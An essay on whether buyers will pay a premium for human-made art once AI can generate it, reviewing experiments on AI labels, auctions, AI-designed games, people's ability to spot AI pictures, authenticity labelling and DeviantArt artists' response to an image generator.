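Prices in 1870s Paris are evidence against the claim that buyers were paying for the person "all along", since the most expensive living painters made smooth, highly finished pictures. The revival of miniatures in the 1890s is a better precedent for Imas, though it came about fifty years after photography and mostly gave work to new painters.

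One of his readers replied that AI automates much more of the work than the camera did, and predicted that more people will make art but fewer will be recognised as artists. Imas's examples of the value buyers place on the person, such as the original *Mona Lisa* and a $6,500 ticket to see Taylor Swift, are compatible with that prediction.

### What people say and what they pay

The human-made premium is the extra amount buyers pay because a person made the work. Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing the maker by changing only the label on a picture. Bellaiche et al. (2023) randomly labelled artworks "human" or "AI", and people rated those labelled AI lower for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, found a similar bias in six experiments with 2,965 people, even where the AI had only assisted a person. According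 to Columbia Business School, half of their 28 images were lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol, and half were generated to resemble them. People generally couldn't tell which were which. The human-made works gained value when people saw them next to work labelled as AI, so an artist may earn a premium only where customers can compare the two side by side.

Music shows the same pattern. ProMarket (2026) reports three studies in which listeners enjoyed AI songs, and even preferred them, until they learned that AI had made them.

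These are mostly opinions, which people can give without spending anything. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested that kind of answer with 654 people who had real money at stake. Readers rated a story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but gave up as much money and time to read it. In an article carried by Stuff (2025), the two economists report that almost 40 percent afterward said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

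Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker auctioned small art prints in a laboratory. They chose pictures whose origin people could not guess, according to *Valuing AI Art* (2024), their plan for the experiment. They titled the resulting paper "No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production". According to their 2026 plan, also called *Valuing AI Art*, they still expected to find a premium for human work in a larger online auction of prints and mugs printed with haiku. That auction was designed to detect a difference of about 58p in the average bid. The resulting paper, *A Silver Lining?*, followed in July.

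Imas's own experiments found much larger effects, but they measured the value of exclusivity. He and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay about twice as much for a product once they learned that some randomly chosen participants couldn't get it. He and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for physical art prints, varying how much AI the descriptions said was involved and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print and 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. If bidders valued the two equally when there were many copies, they would pay 19 percent more for the human-made one when it was unique (1.44 / 1.21). This helps painters who sell originals, but a publisher prints the same book cover thousands of times, so readers who buy the book don't get anything exclusive.

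### The market for computer games

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people will pay for human involvement, with 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 short computer games. Amateurs and 180 professionals, including 70 graphic designers and 51 people from the games industry, each improved simple games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the AI's games, a language model wrote a single instruction to the same agent and couldn't test the result.

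Consumers tried a game and then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for a minute or more instead of the plain version it was based on. A randomly drawn price decided whether they bought it, so they had nothing to gain by lying. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI.

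Consumers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The premium for human-made games was therefore 0.8 cents, or about 2 percent of the price of an amateur's game, and could easily be due to chance. Telling consumers that their money would go to the human designer didn't raise the premium.

The experiment can't rule out a modest premium. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a standard error of about 3 cents, so the true figure could be anywhere from a 5-cent penalty to a 7-cent premium, and 7 cents would be nearly a fifth of the price. The "human-designed" games also involved a good deal of AI, since the people only gave instructions. Buyers who don't care whether a person gave the instructions might still pay more for a picture painted by hand.

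Consumers also knew nothing about the designers, whereas the premium Imas describes depends on knowing an artist's story. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity with a particular producer might create a preference that a label doesn't. Most illustrators have mid-level jobs, and Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to creative work that supports many such jobs, but less clearly to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

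Before they saw the AI's ideas, amateur designers predicted that their own games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. If illustrators are equally overconfident, they will start looking for other work or building a following later than they should.

### Proving that a person made it

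Buyers can pay extra for human work only if they know which work is human. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test from late 2024 in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. The median score was 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. People also tended to think that the pictures they liked were made by humans. They were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures.

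Disliking AI art did little to stop respondents from choosing it. Among those most hostile to it, 47 percent of favourites were AI-generated. At every level of hostility, at least a third of respondents had an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made. If those respondents had been buying, they would have paid the premium for human-made art to whoever ran the generator.

Artists can lose most of the premium this way. Suppose buyers would pay $140 for a print they knew a person had made and $100 for one they knew was AI-generated. Half the prints on sale are human-made, and buyers know that their guesses about which ones are right 60 percent of the time. They therefore pay $124 for a print that looks human-made and $116 for one that looks AI-generated. Human-made prints sell for $120.80 on average and AI prints for $119.20, so the premium shrinks from $40 to $1.60.

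| Correct guesses | Average price, human-made | Average price, AI-generated | Premium that reaches artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $120.00 | $120.00 | $0 |
| 60% | $120.80 | $119.20 | $1.60 |
| 80% | $127.20 | $112.80 | $14.40 |
| 100% | $140.00 | $100.00 | $40.00 |

The share that survives is (2a − 1)², where a is the proportion of correct guesses. Buyers in the 1840s could tell whether they were holding a painting or a photograph, so miniaturists rarely had this problem.

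In *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion*, De Cooman (2025) worries that the art market will erode if people can't tell AI works from human ones, and proposes rules of origin and signalling as remedies. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, already has a labelling scheme for books. Horton has discussed "Verified Human Content" labels for art.

A "made by a person" label is useful only if it is hard to fake, and anyone can tick a box. The live drawing tests that online commission communities use are harder to fake, but they take time. If a test takes half an hour and the artist's time is worth $30 an hour, it costs $15, which is 30 percent of the price of a $50 portrait but 0.3 percent of the price of a $5,000 painting. Artists who sell low-priced work are therefore least able to afford the test, though they most need the proof.

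The top of the market already has such checks. Adler (2023), a law professor, argues that art prices depend on a "norm of authenticity", a shared agreement about which objects are genuine, rather than on copyright. She also thinks this agreement is largely fictional and often arbitrary, which makes it a questionable basis for an illustrator's income.

### Who would collect it

Buyers may care more about the name on a picture than about whether a person drew it. A 2025 Christie's sale of AI art raised $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). One AI-driven "data painting" by Refik Anadol, who had already shown work at Davos, brought in $277,200 of that, or 38 percent. This supports Imas's claim that the person matters to buyers, although the picture was made by a machine.

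Botto is a harder case for Imas's argument. The Art Newspaper (2025) describes it as a semi-autonomous AI artist that has earned more than $6 million. Mario Klingemann conceived it, and an online organisation of 5,000 people guides it with feedback. People are therefore involved, but none of them is the artist in the sense that Taylor Swift is.

An artist's name can also earn money for someone else, such as a person who types "Greg Rutkowski" into an image generator. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) found that adding an artist's name to the prompt made people like the resulting picture more and raised what they would pay for products that carried it. It also found that buyers placed some value on compensating the artists, unlike the consumers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, who were paying for games by strangers.

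The case for a premium is weakest for commercial work, which is what most illustrators do. In *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, Messer (2024) ran three experiments with 560 people on art a person had made with AI's help. People liked a work less when they learned about the AI, especially if the artist had used it for the layout and composition rather than for the idea. They also admired the artist less. Both findings would support Imas, but the penalty was smaller for art that people saw as commercial, such as stock images and illustrations.

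The site Goldberg and Lam studied required sellers to label AI pictures, but sales of human-made pictures still fell by about a third.

Some commercial clients do care who made a picture, usually because their own customers might. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that McDonald's in the Netherlands pulled an AI-made Christmas advert after a backlash from viewers, and that brands selling clothes, cookware and baby products now promote their human-made content. Fantasy-game companies have to consider fans like Rutkowski's, but people buying cereal or printer paper don't know who drew the box, so the manufacturer risks little by generating the picture.

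### Digital artists and craft makers on DeviantArt

Artists could try to show that a person made their work by using physical materials, since a hand-stitched picture is harder to fake than an image file. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2025) compared digital artists with artists who make physical work on DeviantArt, a site where artists show and sell their work. On 11 November 2022, the site introduced an image generator called DreamUp, and artists discovered that their pictures would be used for AI training by default.

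Lin followed 4,388 digital artists and 559 makers of crafts such as jewellery, dolls and cross-stitch from January 2021 to December 2023, leaving out anyone who had adopted AI. After DreamUp arrived, the digital artists' uploads fell 21 percent relative to the craft makers'. They had been posting about 1.4 pictures a month, so the fall amounts to roughly one fewer picture every three months. When Lin reduced the influence of extreme posting records, the fall was between 10 and 19 percent.

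Among the artists who also had Instagram accounts, uploads to DeviantArt fell 24 percent and Instagram posts fell 6 percent, though the Instagram drop could be chance. Lin concludes that these artists kept making pictures but withheld them from DeviantArt. That is plausible, and it matches what photographers did after Unsplash released their work for training. But the Instagram figure is also consistent with a fall of 18 percent or a rise of 8 percent, so the artists may have made fewer pictures too.

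Each picture the digital artists posted got about as many views and favourites as before, whereas on Pixiv bookmarks fell by nearly a third. Lin therefore attributes the withdrawal to anger or fear of future competition.

These artists left a website, but they apparently went on making digital pictures and showing them on Instagram. The study also doesn't test whether crafts are a refuge. Lin sorted artists by their specialism and used the craft makers only as a comparison, so there is no measure of how many illustrators took up embroidery, and there is no data on earnings. Part of the 21 percent relative fall could even come from craft makers posting more. If they had posted 10 percent more and digital artists 13 percent less, the figure would be the same.

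In any case, crafts would have room for few displaced artists. If all the digital artists in Lin's sample switched to crafts, there would be almost nine times as many craft makers. With a price elasticity of 1, the price of their work would fall to about a ninth of its current level. Rising incomes could prevent that, as Imas hopes, but with an income elasticity of 1.5, incomes would have to more than quadruple.
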